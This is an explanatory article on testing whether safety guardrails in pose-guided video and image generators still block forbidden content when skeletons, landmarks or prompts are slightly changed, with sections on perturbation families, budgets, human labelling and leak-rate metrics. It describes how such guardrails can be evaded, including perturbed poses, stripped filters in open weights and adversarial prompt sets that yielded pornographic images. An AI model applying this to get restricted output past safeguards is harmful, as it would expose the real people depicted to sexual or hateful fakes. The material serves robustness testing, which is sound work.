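# Do safety guardrails in conditional generators survive small changes to the input, and how can this be tested?

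## How conditional generators work and where a guardrail can act

A conditional generator is a machine-learning model that produces an image, a video or speech controlled by a *conditioning input*, such as a text prompt, a photo, a voice sample or a drawing of a body position. Filmmakers and advertisers use these models to animate characters and digital avatars. The same models can place a real person in a sexual video or show them performing a hateful salute, so developers add *guardrails*. A guardrail is any mechanism meant to stop a generator from producing what its policy forbids (the *restricted output*). Many guardrails work by recognising something in the input, so one that blocks a forbidden pose may not block the same pose with the left arm a few pixels higher.

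Pose-guided video generation is a convenient example because its input is simple. The user supplies one photo of a person, called the reference image, and a sequence of pose skeletons, one per video frame. The model returns a video of that person making those movements. *One Image Is Enough* (Pinon, Orsini and colleagues, 2026) describes this pairing of inputs as the setting the field has converged on.

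A pose skeleton is a stick figure. Software such as OpenPose or DWPose locates the shoulders, elbows, knees and other joints in each frame of a filmed performance and records each joint as a pair of coordinates, called a *keypoint*. Lines between the keypoints form the limbs. The figure has no clothes or surroundings, so it doesn't show whether a kneeling person is a prisoner or a gardener.

### From noise to video

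Most of these systems build on latent diffusion, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced to reduce the computation needed to generate images. An encoder network compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the *latent*, and a decoder network turns a latent back into a picture. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight (one of the settings they tested), a picture of 768 by 768 pixels becomes a grid of 96 by 96 cells. All the computationally heavy steps then run on this smaller grid.

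During training, the procedure mixes random noise into the latent, sometimes a trace and sometimes so much that nothing of the picture remains. A third network, the denoising network, learns to estimate the noise. Training minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise that went in, $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ is the encoded conditioning input, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate. In words: make the average squared gap between the real noise and the guessed noise as small as possible. Nothing in this formula refers to safety. The network learns to produce whatever picture goes with $c$.

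Generation reverses this process, starting from a latent of pure noise. The network estimates the noise and a sampling routine removes some of it. These two steps repeat until the latent is clean and can be passed to the decoder. Because the starting noise is random, the same photo and skeletons give a somewhat different video on each run unless the user fixes the random seed.

Later systems still broadly follow the design of *Animate Anyone* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2023). It draws each set of keypoints as a skeleton image and passes the image through four convolution layers (banks of small sliding filters), which shrink it to the size of the latent. It then adds the result, cell by cell, to the noisy latent before the latent enters the denoising network. A near-copy of the denoising network extracts visual detail from the photo and feeds it in through attention, which lets each region of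 the new frame draw on related regions of the photo. Further layers link the same position across successive frames so that clothes and faces do not flicker. Generation takes 20 denoising steps.

Newer models replace the convolutional denoising network with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. *PoseAnything* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to give such a model the pose: stacking the encoded skeleton on the latent as extra channels, adding it after a small network has reshaped it, and placing the two side by side. Stacking worked best in that comparison. *Wan-Animate* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses addition. In all these schemes, the model receives the skeleton as image-like features, not as a label such as "kneeling", so a guardrail inside the model has to detect a forbidden pose from the same features that steer the permitted ones.

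Portrait animation uses *facial landmarks*, the coordinates of marked points such as the corners of the mouth, instead of a body skeleton. *AniPortrait* (Wei, Yang and Wang, 2024) works in two stages. One set of networks predicts a 3D face and head position from a speech recording and projects them to 2D landmarks. A diffusion model then turns the landmarks and a portrait photo into video. Wei, Yang and Wang started with the Animate Anyone design but found its simple pose encoder too crude for lips. Their version feeds landmark features into the denoising network at several scales, supplies the photo's landmarks for comparison, and draws the upper and lower lip in different colours.

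Errors also matter more in faces than in bodies. Cheng and colleagues therefore use cropped images of the driving performer's face instead of landmarks. They argue that landmark extraction loses fine detail and that landmarks must be very precise, especially when one person's expressions drive another person's face. A displacement that hardly matters at the elbow may change an expression at the mouth, so "a small change to the input" cannot mean the same number of pixels for faces and bodies.

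Developers usually *fine-tune* an existing model, which means continuing its training on new examples, rather than train one from scratch. Full fine-tuning can change every weight (the numbers the network has learned). *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) instead freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a small correction $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are long, thin matrices. The new matrix is $W_0 + BA$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a correction of rank 4 needs 8,000 new numbers instead of a million.

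### Three places for a guardrail

*PoseGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trains refusal into a pose-guided video model, sorts defences into input filtering, mechanisms inside the model and output screening.

An input filter runs before generation and can inspect only the prompt, the photo or the skeletons. It saves compute because a blocked request never reaches the generator. However, the harm may come from a combination of inputs. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026), a test set for models that turn a starting frame and a text prompt into a video, contains a frame of hands next to a knife. Depending on the prompt, the video shows the hands chopping vegetables or depicts self-harm. A filter that inspects only the frame cannot distinguish these cases. Skeletons are arguably even harder to judge on their own, because whether a gesture is offensive depends largely on who makes it and where.

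An output filter inspects the finished picture, which is what the policy is about. *Unveiling the Attribute Misbinding Threat in Identity-Preserving Models* (2025) describes the filter that comes with Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model. It compares a numerical summary of the image with stored sexual concepts and blurs the image if it finds a match. The safety classifiers in OpenAI's *Sora 2* cover output video frames and audio transcripts as well as prompts. An output filter runs only after the operator has used the compute for the whole generation.

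A developer can build a guardrail into the model itself in two ways. One is to fine-tune the weights so that certain inputs lead to harmless outputs. The other is to leave the weights unchanged and attach checks to the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing a picture. *InGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, takes the second approach for text-to-image models. One classifier grades each prompt from the generator's own encoding of it, a second component alters the encoding of risky prompts so that the model produces a safe picture, and a detector examines the half-denoised latent. When the detector stopped a request, it saved 50% to 55.6% of the denoising steps.

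Commercial services usually combine several layers of guardrails. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a policy check before the request reaches the image model, a monitor on all input text and images, and a check on the finished image. OpenAI tested these layers together with prompts written to provoke violations. For the main model, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a safe image, 21.9% led to an unsafe image that was blocked, and 1.09% would have shown the user a forbidden image. These shares varied considerably by subject. For sexual content, only 10.4% ended in a safe image and 89.1% were blocked, so safety depended almost entirely on the filters.

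That matters because only the operator can remove the filters on a hosted service, but once a developer publishes the weights, anyone who runs the model can leave out the input and output checks. They can also leave out InGuard's components, which sit inside the generation pipeline but outside the original weights. Refusal that fine-tuning has written into the weights survives the removal of filters, which is the main reason Wang and colleagues give for building PoseGuard that way. They call the result tamper-resistant, which seems too strong. Further fine-tuning can undo earlier fine-tuning, and if an unguarded version of the model is already public, a determined user can run that instead. A LoRA correction that the developer ships as a separate file protects no better than a filter, since the user can decline to load it.

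Black Forest Labs (2026), which publishes open-weight image models, fine-tunes them to suppress certain concepts, supplies filters with them, and makes the use of filters a condition of its licence. The licence gives companies that deploy the models a reason to keep the filters on, but it does not make it impossible to switch them off.

### What counts as a refusal, a leak and a false refusal

Refusal takes several forms. A service may return an error message or no image at all. A fine-tuned model can output only pictures, so its developers choose one to represent refusal, such as a black frame or a blurred copy of the reference photo. InGuard is designed to produce a safe image that keeps as much of the request as possible. Voice-cloning systems can read the text in a substitute voice. The form of refusal affects testing, because error messages are easy to count, but a tester has to judge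 whether a half-darkened video in which the gesture is still recognizable is a refusal.

*Input-conditioned refusal* is refusal triggered by recognising something in the conditioning input rather than in the finished output. It can happen in more than one of the three places where a guardrail can act. A filter that rejects a skeleton before generation qualifies, and so does a network whose weights map that skeleton to a black frame. Stable Diffusion's blurring check does not, because it depends only on the finished image.

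Such a guardrail can fail in two directions. A *leak* occurs when a restricted input gets through and the restricted output appears. A *false refusal* is the blocking of an input that the policy allows. Leaks attract more attention, but a leak figure alone means little, since a guardrail that blocks everything never leaks. False refusals are not rare, either. In *SafeEditor* (2025), an input filter named LatentGuard wrongly rejected between 16.75% and 29.32% of harmless cases across three sets of results, and an output filter, LLaVAGuard, between 10.47% and 16.93%. (These figures come from a paper that proposes a competing method, so they may not show the filters at their best.)

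### Why inputs change without an adversary

A *perturbation* is a small change to the conditioning input, whether deliberate or accidental. It is *meaning-preserving* if the policy would still forbid the resulting output. Fair tests need this distinction because a guardrail should allow the output if the change turns a forbidden salute into a wave. Some people add invisible noise to their own photos so that generators cannot animate them properly, but that is a different technique.

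Much of the variation comes from the software that extracts the skeleton. In *FlowDance*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoided running a 2D pose estimator directly on their dance videos because fast movement and limbs that hide one another often caused missing leg keypoints and noticeable drift in the hands. To compensate for such errors, the video model MimicMotion uses the estimator's confidence in each detection to improve the skeleton map, according to *DANCER* (2025). But an animation model that receives only the pose sequence cannot correct errors in it, as Li and colleagues observe of systems that compute the poses in a separate earlier stage. A guardrail that receives only this sequence cannot correct them either.

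The performer in the driving video and the person in the photo also rarely share proportions or stand in the same part of the frame. *One-to-All Animation* (2025) treats this mismatch as a problem that earlier methods left unsolved. The usual remedy is retargeting. Cheng and colleagues compute the length ratio of each limb between the two people, adjust the skeleton's bones to match, and shift the whole figure to where the person in the photo stands, using the feet as the anchor in full-length shots and the neck in closer ones. If a straight arm measures 200 pixels and the person in the photo has arms 10% longer, the wrist moves 20 pixels without anyone trying to evade a guardrail.

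Retargeting also means that the skeleton a user submits may not be the one the network receives. A filter before this step checks one set of coordinates while the generator works from another. Wan-Animate's developers advise against retargeting in the mode that replaces a person in an existing video, so the same filmed gesture can reach the model in two shapes, depending on the mode. Cropping has a similar effect because it moves every keypoint relative to the edges of the frame and may cut off the feet.

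Accidental changes of this kind and deliberate searches for a failure need different measures. Accidental changes follow some distribution, and the relevant measure is how often the guardrail fails across it. Someone who searches deliberately needs only one failure and can keep trying. If 1% of random variants of a forbidden pose get past the guardrail, an ordinary user who submits one variant has a 1% chance of getting the restricted video. A person who tries 100 independent variants has a chance of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, of getting it at least once. A search that uses feedback from the model to choose the next attempt would normally need fewer tries than random guessing.

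A fixed list of hostile inputs falls somewhere between the two. The Alibaba team tested five newer image models on two older collections of adversarial prompts, both optimised against earlier models. Prompts from Ring-A-Bell produced pornographic images 45% to 60% of the time, and those from MMA-Diffusion did so 1% to 26% of the time. The low figures are weak evidence of safety because the prompts were not optimised against the models being tested.

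## Choosing the small changes: shifts, rotations and joint movements

A robustness test starts from an input that the guardrail already blocks. The tester changes the input by a known amount, runs the generator again and checks whether the guardrail still blocks it. Choosing the changes is the hard part, because a forbidden gesture can keep its meaning after a long shift across the frame but lose it when one arm drops slightly.

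### The test in symbols

Let $c$ be a restricted input, such as a sequence of skeletons making a forbidden salute, and let $G$ be the generator with its guardrail. A transformation $T$ changes $c$ by an amount $d$, such as 20 pixels to the left or 10 degrees at the elbow. The *perturbation budget* $D$ is the set of amounts the test allows. For each $d$ in $D$, the tester checks whether $G$ still refuses $T(c,d)$.

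The definition also needs a judge and a comparison model. Call the same generator without its guardrail $G_0$, and let $L$ be the label that the policy gives to a finished video: restricted, allowed or unrecognisable. A case counts only if

$$G(c)\ \text{refuses},\qquad d\in D,\qquad L\big(G_0(T(c,d))\big)=\text{restricted}.$$

The first condition separates stability from coverage. If the guardrail misses the original salute, a leak on a shifted copy can't be attributed to the shift. The last condition checks that there is still something to block. A badly distorted skeleton may make even the unguarded generator produce a smear, in which case the absence of a salute isn't evidence that the guardrail worked.

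*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) builds similar definitions for image classifiers. It assumes an ideal labeller that gives each input its true class or puts it in a "garbage class". For a conditional generator it makes more sense to label the output, since Wang and colleagues define an unsafe pose by the risk in the resulting video and not by the pose's geometry.

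The photo and random seed should stay the same across runs so that only the skeleton differs. Outside testers of a hosted service usually have no access to $G_0$. They can instead run the changed skeleton through a comparable open model, although two generators may draw the same skeleton differently.

### Moving the whole figure

*Translation* adds the same offset $(t_x, t_y)$ to every keypoint, which moves the figure across the frame without changing its angles or limb lengths.

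*Scaling* multiplies every keypoint's distance from an anchor, such as the middle of the torso, by a factor $s$. Using the same factor horizontally and vertically preserves the angles. *VividAnimator* (2025), a system that animates the upper body, uses separate horizontal and vertical factors to fit a driving pose to a new person, which changes the angles. For example, stretching only the height by 10% moves a limb from 45 degrees to almost 48.

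*Rotation* turns the figure about an anchor by an angle $\theta$. A keypoint at distance $R$ from the anchor moves $2R\sin(\theta/2)$, so a 10-degree turn about the hips moves a head 400 pixels away by about 70 pixels. The joint angles stay the same, but the body's orientation to the ground changes. A turn of a few degrees looks like a tilted camera, while a 90-degree turn makes a standing person appear to be lying on the floor.

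Wang and colleagues tested PoseGuard on these three families. They are a sensible place to start because they occur in normal use. For example, the demonstrations in *StableAnimator++* (2025) include skeletons that differ from the person in the photo in size or position. They are also fairly easy tests, because all three leave the limbs in nearly the same relation to one another, and two of them would hardly affect a guardrail that normalises position and size before it checks the pose.

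### Changing the figure itself

To *bend one joint*, the tester rotates every keypoint farther along the limb around that joint by a chosen angle. Bending the elbow moves the wrist and hand, while bending the shoulder also moves the elbow. Bone lengths do not change. Of all the families of changes, this one probably most directly affects what makes a gesture forbidden or harmless.

For *changed limb proportions*, the tester multiplies each bone's length by a ratio and keeps the angles fixed. *Adversarial Bone Length Attack on Action Recognition* (2021) treats these changes as a separate category and tests them on models that classify actions from skeletons. About 30 numbers describe the entire change, whereas moving every joint separately in every frame takes thousands. According to the paper, such changes are more realistic than most because they require only that the extraction software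 measure the limbs wrongly.

*Random keypoint noise* displaces each keypoint independently, and its parameter is the standard deviation of the displacement. The tester can draw new noise for every frame, which makes the skeleton jitter, or use one draw for the whole sequence, which gives a steady figure with slightly misplaced joints. The two could affect a guardrail quite differently, so both are worth testing.

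Noise of this kind imitates only the mildest errors of pose-estimation software. Ronchi and Perona (2017), in *Benchmarking and Error Diagnosis in Multi-Instance Pose Estimation*, distinguish four kinds of error: jitter (a small displacement), misses (a keypoint far from any body part), inversions (left and right exchanged) and swaps (a joint taken from another person). In the two leading estimators of 2016, jitter was among the most frequent errors but had little effect on the score, while misses lowered it the most. Inversions were concentrated in the legs. The categories are still a useful checklist, although the estimators are old.

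For *missing or low-confidence keypoints*, testers can vary which points disappear and for how many frames, or the confidence threshold below which the software deletes a point. Without its wrist keypoint, an arm ends at the elbow. The concern is that the guardrail may then miss the gesture while the generator fills in the forearm anyway. Extraction errors do reach the finished video. *Beyond Skeletons* (2026) shows an incorrect skeleton map leading to malformed hands, and reports that skeleton-based methods often confuse which of two arms is in front.

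*Facial landmark shifts* move a group of points such as the mouth corners, brows or eyelids. It is better to measure these shifts as a fraction of the distance between the eyes than in pixels, because a fraction suits faces of any size. The tester also has to separate expression from face shape. Raising the mouth corners makes a smile, but moving them outwards may only indicate a wider face. *One-to-All Animation* perturbs the facial keypoints during training, with the body keypoints fixed, so that the model takes the person's identity from the photo and not from the driving face. A guardrail for forbidden expressions has to ignore differences in face shape if the generator ignores them.

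*Timing changes* can leave the coordinates in each frame untouched. Their parameters are a speed factor, a starting offset and the number of frames the performer holds the gesture. At 24 frames per second, a two-frame salute lasts a twelfth of a second. The people who label the video have to decide whether that still violates the policy.

Some combinations of changes are anatomically absurd, and earlier work on skeleton classifiers offers limits that could exclude them. *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (2019) bounds each joint's displacement, constrains bone lengths, and discourages jitter and implausible bodies. *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2020) keeps bone lengths roughly constant, limits changes in joint angles, and restricts speeds. These limits suit an attacker who must act out the altered movement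 in front of a camera. They would rule out the changes to bone length, and they are too strict for testing deliberate misuse of an animation model, whose user may be able to edit the skeleton directly. In that test, an odd skeleton is fair as long as the unguarded generator still turns it into a restricted video.

Ordinary use also mixes the families, since retargeting can change scale, limb lengths and position at once. A tester who tries only such mixtures won't know which change caused a failure, so each family should be tested alone first.

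### Why pixel distance is a poor guide to meaning

Suppose a forearm is 150 pixels long in the frame. Turning it by 10 degrees about the elbow moves the wrist

$$2 \times 150 \times \sin(5^\circ) \approx 26\ \text{pixels}.$$

Moving the wrist alone by 26 pixels may be enough to turn a forbidden gesture into something else, or to make it ambiguous. Shifting the whole skeleton 26 pixels to the right moves every joint just as far but leaves the gesture the same, unless the figure runs into the edge of the frame or into another person.

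Under a limit on how far any one joint may move, the shift and the bent elbow count as equally large. Other common measures rate the harmless shift as the larger change. For a skeleton of 17 keypoints, with no separate keypoints for the hand, the average displacement is 26 pixels for the shift and about 1.5 pixels for the bent elbow, which makes the shift 17 times larger by that measure.

A better distance formula will not remove the problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance "aligned" with the true labels if, from any starting input, every input with the same label is closer than every input with a different label. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With an aligned distance, one could label any new pose correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour, so the distance could itself serve as the guardrail.

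The same team showed that a numerical limit on changes to an input does not ensure that its meaning stays the same. One of the handwritten-digit classifiers they studied had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, changing each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 could not alter its answer. The researchers then edited digits by hand within that limit, and in 88% of cases human labellers saw a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of these images. The guarantee was sound, but it covered changes that should have altered the answer. A guardrail with the same flaw would still refuse after a change had turned the salute into a wave.

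### Checking that the changed input is still restricted

Somebody therefore has to relabel the perturbed cases. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) calls a changed text valid if it keeps the original's class label, and tests this by asking people. Researchers who run such checks have often had to discard a good part of their data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that standard attacks invalidated about 10% of the test images in CIFAR10, a set of small photos.

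Losses in text can be much larger. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people rewrote passages until a classifier's label changed, and other people judged that only 58% of the results had kept their original sentiment. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a language benchmark, filtered its generated examples in stages. In one stage, five annotators judged each remaining example, which was kept if at least four agreed on its original label. The whole process removed about 86% of the generated examples in a sentiment task and 87% in a logical inference task.

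Poses may do better or worse than text, but the same procedure applies. Annotators should watch the videos from the unguarded generator, because a stick figure leaves out much of what the policy covers. They should not know which videos come from changed skeletons, and the set should include unchanged originals. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* uses originals to check the annotators. If annotators label 10% of the unchanged restricted videos as allowed, a similar share among the perturbed ones is not evidence that the perturbation changed anything.

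Tramèr and colleagues accepted a label when 70% of their annotators agreed; requiring four out of five to agree is stricter. Either rule gives cleaner labels but removes the borderline poses on which a guardrail is most likely to be unreliable. It seems better to count these poses and report them separately than to drop them.

A written rule is cheaper than a panel and labels a given pose the same way every time. For a raised-arm gesture, it might specify ranges for the shoulder and elbow angles. The tester can compute these angles from the keypoints, as Balci, Sayin and colleagues (2026) do in *Reliability assessment of markerless technologies in biomechanical motion analysis*. They define the elbow angle as the angle between the line from shoulder to elbow and the line from elbow to wrist. Such a rule can label thousands of variants in seconds, but it is a crude detector of forbidden poses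 and ignores who is in the photo. People should check a sample of its labels, mostly near the boundary.

Without labels showing the correct verdicts, even a clear change in a guardrail's behaviour is hard to interpret. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) studies text guardrails whose input includes retrieved documents, and counts every change of verdict as a "flip". As the paper notes, this count cannot show whether a flip corrected a mistake or introduced one.

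### Matched inputs on the allowed side

The test set also needs allowed inputs, to expose false refusals. Ordinary ones, such as a person walking, help only a little because they are easy to tell apart from restricted inputs. Allowed inputs that differ from a restricted one only in the feature that makes it restricted are more informative.

Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPairs*, built 1,510 such pairs of images, some of which differ by an insulting gesture or a symbol. They started with unsafe images and a written policy. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote an instruction to remove the unsafe element, and an image editor carried it out. GPT-4o then answered yes-or-no questions about what should and should not have changed. That check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the remainder, leaving roughly one in five usable. They worked from unsafe to safe because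 an unsafe image usually has one offending feature, while there are many ways to make a safe image unsafe.

None of the vision-language models tested (models that answer questions about images) classified more than 76% of the images in these pairs correctly, although each was given the full policy. GPT-4o scored 63.1%, compared with 68.1% on the collection that supplied the unsafe originals. The most common mistake on a pair was to call both images safe. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so we can infer little about current ones from their scores, but GPT-4o's drop shows how much easier an unmatched test set can be.

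Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, use pairs that differ even less. Each of their 60 pairs combines one request with two images, such as a question about crossing the road with a green traffic light in one image and a red one in the other. The edited region covers a median of 2.65% of the image. Their editing software also altered pixels elsewhere, so they pasted the edited region back into the safe image to make everything outside it identical. Two annotators independently checked every label. A model passes a pair only if it gets both images right, so a model that always refuses scores zero. The three main models passed 28, 15 and 23 of the 60 pairs.

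Skeletons make this kind of control easy, because the tester can copy every coordinate except the ones under study. The tester bends the forearm a little further each time until the annotators change their label. Tramèr and colleagues give this point a formula, the smallest change that moves an input $x$ with label $y$ into another recognisable class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : L(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\text{unrecognisable}\}\}.$$

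For poses, $L$ is again the label on the unguarded video. If annotators still label the gesture forbidden at 10 degrees but harmless at 20, those two skeletons form a matched pair. Distance must be measured within one family of changes at a time, since 20 degrees at the elbow isn't comparable to 20 degrees at the knee. Allowed inputs should also receive the same noise and missing keypoints as restricted ones. Otherwise a guardrail that refuses any noisy or incomplete skeleton would look robust.

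### Setting a realistic budget

The remaining choice is how large the changes should be. For accidental changes, the published accuracy of pose-estimation software gives a starting point. The standard score is *object keypoint similarity* (OKS), which compares estimated keypoints with hand-labelled ones:

$$\mathrm{OKS}=\frac{\sum_i \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{d_i^2}{2s^2k_i^2}\right)\delta(v_i>0)}{\sum_i \delta(v_i>0)}$$

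Here $d_i$ is the distance in pixels between the estimate and the label for keypoint $i$. *SDPose* (2025) defines the size $s$ as the square root of the person's area in the image. The term $\delta(v_i>0)$ is 1 for a labelled keypoint and 0 otherwise, so unlabelled points are not counted. A perfect estimate scores 1.

The constant $k_i$ sets the tolerance for each joint. According to Ronchi and Perona, it reflects how consistently people clicked on that joint in 5,000 images with repeated annotations. The scoring code for COCO, a large collection of labelled photos, sets $k_i$ to twice a listed value $\sigma_i$. A copy of the code on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and code, and the documentation of MMPose, a pose-estimation toolbox, both list $\sigma_i$ as 0.026 for the nose, 0.062 for the wrist and 0.107 for the hip. The hip has a larger value than the nose because people agree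 much less on where it is.

Ronchi and Perona treat a similarity above 0.85 for a single keypoint as within the error of human annotators, and 0.5 to 0.85 as jitter. Solving the formula for $d_i$ turns these thresholds into distances. For a person with an area of 160,000 pixels ($s=400$), who would fill about a quarter of a 768 by 768 frame, they are:

| Keypoint | $\sigma_i$ | Displacement at similarity 0.85 | Displacement at similarity 0.5 |
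|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 0.026 | 12 pixels | 24 pixels |
| Wrist | 0.062 | 28 pixels | 58 pixels |
| Elbow | 0.072 | 33 pixels | 68 pixels |
| Hip | 0.107 | 49 pixels | 101 pixels |

At this size, the 26-pixel wrist movement from the forearm example is within ordinary human labelling error, so two careful annotators could place the wrist that far apart.

OKS is good for scaling noise to each joint, but it measures changes in meaning no better than pixel distance does. For a figure visible from the hips up, with 13 labelled keypoints, bending the elbow by 10 degrees leaves an OKS of 0.99, while shifting the whole figure by 26 pixels lowers it to 0.76. A budget of "OKS above 0.9" would therefore allow the elbow bend, which may alter the gesture, and exclude the shift, which cannot.

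Faces and hands need their own constants. In *ZoomNAS* (2022), three annotators labelled the same 500 images to measure how much their labels varied for face, hand and foot keypoints. Body keypoints varied more than face and hand keypoints, so a budget based on body keypoints would be too loose for a mouth.

Software errors are often larger than the disagreement between people. Rode, Dunkel and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of monocular human pose estimation models for clinical movement analysis*, compared 11 open-source estimators with a marker-based motion-capture system while 25 people did physical exercises. Depending on the estimator, the average joint error within the image plane was 72 to 122 millimetres. If the 150-pixel forearm represents a real length of 25 centimetres, this error equals about 43 to 73 pixels. The average error was 21.5 to 28.9 degrees for the elbow angle and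 9.3 to 21.9 degrees for the knee angle. A test that bends the elbow by only 5 degrees would therefore cover a small part of the variation that ordinary software introduces.

Those errors may be smaller for a person who faces the camera and moves slowly. *Concurrent Validation of a Multi-Camera Markerless Motion Capture System Against Inertial Sensors* reports smaller errors for an eight-camera system, which typically differed from body-worn sensors by about 12 degrees at the elbow and under 8 at the shoulder, knee and hip, but few people who animate a photo have eight cameras. Balci and colleagues compared MediaPipe's 2D estimates with marker-based capture in a single participant and found that agreement ranged from 0.47 to 0.98 (1 is perfect), depending on the joint and movement. One angle budget for the whole body would therefore be too strict for some joints and too lax for others.

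DWPose, the software that Wang and colleagues used to extract their skeletons, is also more accurate for some body parts than others. *CIGPose* (2026) lists DWPose's average precision, a score out of 100 that combines results at OKS thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The most accurate DWPose version in that comparison scores 88.7 for faces, 72.2 for bodies and 62.1 for hands. The low score for hands matters because moving one finger can turn a greeting into an insult. Average precision does not convert into pixels, so a tester who wants a distribution of errors should run the extractor on labelled footage and record the error at each joint.

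Estimator error limits the size of the changes to test only when the changes are accidental. Someone trying to get a restricted video has no reason to stay within that limit, so a test of deliberate evasion should extend to the point where annotators no longer call the output restricted. Estimator error can also go past that point. If a typical elbow error is 20 degrees and the gesture loses its meaning at 15, some accidental errors will turn a forbidden salute into an allowed video. The guardrail should let those videos through, even though the performer made the salute.

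## Measuring whether the guardrail held: scores, trials and worst cases

After running the changed inputs through the guarded generator, the tester has to decide whether the guardrail held for each output. Some published tests measure how far the output has moved from what the unguarded model produces, while others check whether the restricted content appears. Measuring distance takes fewer resources and is still common, but a large distance doesn't show that the output is safe.

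### Distances between guarded and unguarded outputs

Image and video tests mostly use three scores:

- *SSIM* (structural similarity) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. Identical images score 1.
- *PSNR* (peak signal-to-noise ratio) converts the average squared pixel difference into decibels. Higher values mean more similar images.
- *LPIPS* (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a neural network and measures how far apart their features are. Identical images score 0.

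Wang and colleagues compute all three scores between the videos that the guarded and unguarded models make from the same unsafe pose, and treat a larger gap as stronger suppression. Researchers who add protective noise to photos follow the same convention. *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (2025) says a large deviation "signifies a successful defense", and *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) still reports all three scores. Tests of voice cloning use speaker-similarity scores instead.

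Protecting a photo can change an editor's output substantially without blocking the requested edit, as Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation*. They asked an image editor to turn a woman into a witch. The editor added witch makeup to the unprotected photo, but gave two protected copies features such as a pointed hat instead. These two pictures scored 14.5 and 21.3 decibels when compared with the original edit, which indicates a big difference from it. Both still showed a witch, so both protections had failed.

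Their larger results show the same problem. In 500 edits with instructions that the protections had not been optimised for, the ACE method changed the output more than the PhotoGD method by both PSNR and LPIPS, but it stopped fewer of the edits (44% against 55%). The equivalent in a pose test would be a video in which the jacket changes colour but the salute remains.

A successful refusal can also produce only a small distance. When Wang and colleagues used a blurred copy of the photo as the refusal image, SSIM stayed near 0.79, while a success score that they didn't define was between 0.96 and 1. Randomness makes the scores harder to interpret, because two unguarded runs with different seeds already differ. According to *HumanVid* (2024), all three scores are reliable for human animation only if the camera is still and the person doesn't turn.

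PSNR has a further problem in this field. The formula is

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between pixel values from 0 to 255. *TalkingPose* (2025) traces inconsistent PSNR values in earlier papers to the evaluation code of DisCo, a human-animation model, which did this calculation with integers that could overflow. *High Quality Human Image Animation using Regional Supervision and Motion Blur Condition* (2024) also reports a PSNR fault in that code. An 8-bit integer can't hold a value above 255, so a pixel difference of 100, whose square is 10,000, would count as 16. With this fault PSNR can never fall below 24 decibels, and two images whose differences cover all values evenly score about 28.

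PoseGuard reports about 27.5 decibels for suppressed poses, although many of the outputs are nearly black. Calculated correctly, 27.5 decibels means a typical difference of only 11 brightness levels out of 255. A black frame compared with a picture of brightness 100 would score about 8 decibels. Wang and colleagues cite DisCo as one source of their metrics but don't name the code they ran, so overflow is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

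Distances are more useful for allowed inputs. If the guarded and unguarded models produce nearly the same video from the same seed, the guardrail has not interfered, and nobody needs to watch both. A large distance may indicate a false refusal, which a person can then check.

### Checking for restricted content

The direct method is to examine each output and decide whether it shows what the policy forbids. The *leak rate* is the share of restricted inputs for which it does. For $N$ restricted inputs $c_i$, each changed by an amount $d$ and run with $K$ random seeds, it is

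$$\text{leak rate}(d)=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[L(G(T(c_i,d),k))=\text{restricted}\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the guarded video is labeled "restricted" and 0 otherwise. With one seed per input, its average is the share of inputs whose guarded video gets that label.

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) call the same quantity the concept reproduction rate in *M-ErasureBench*, a paper on *concept erasure*, which means editing a generator so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. They generated 150 images for each of ten object classes, with five prompt wordings and 30 seeds, and used the object detector GroundingDINO to look for the object. The detector found it in 96.1% of the unedited model's images. In the other 3.9%, either the model had failed to draw the object or the detector had missed it, and a tester who did not measure this baseline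 would wrongly attribute those failures to the guardrail.

For poses, the tester can run pose-estimation software on the finished video and compare the keypoints it detects with those in the submitted skeleton. *TalkingPose* uses the average distance between them as one measure of animation quality. However, the software often finds nothing in badly damaged frames, and a plain average leaves those frames out. On one set of dance videos, it detected only about 29% of the hands, and correcting for the missed detections raised one model's hand error from 2.91 to 10.07. The omission would be worse in a guardrail test, because black frames contain no keypoints and the average would cover only the frames in which the guardrail had failed.

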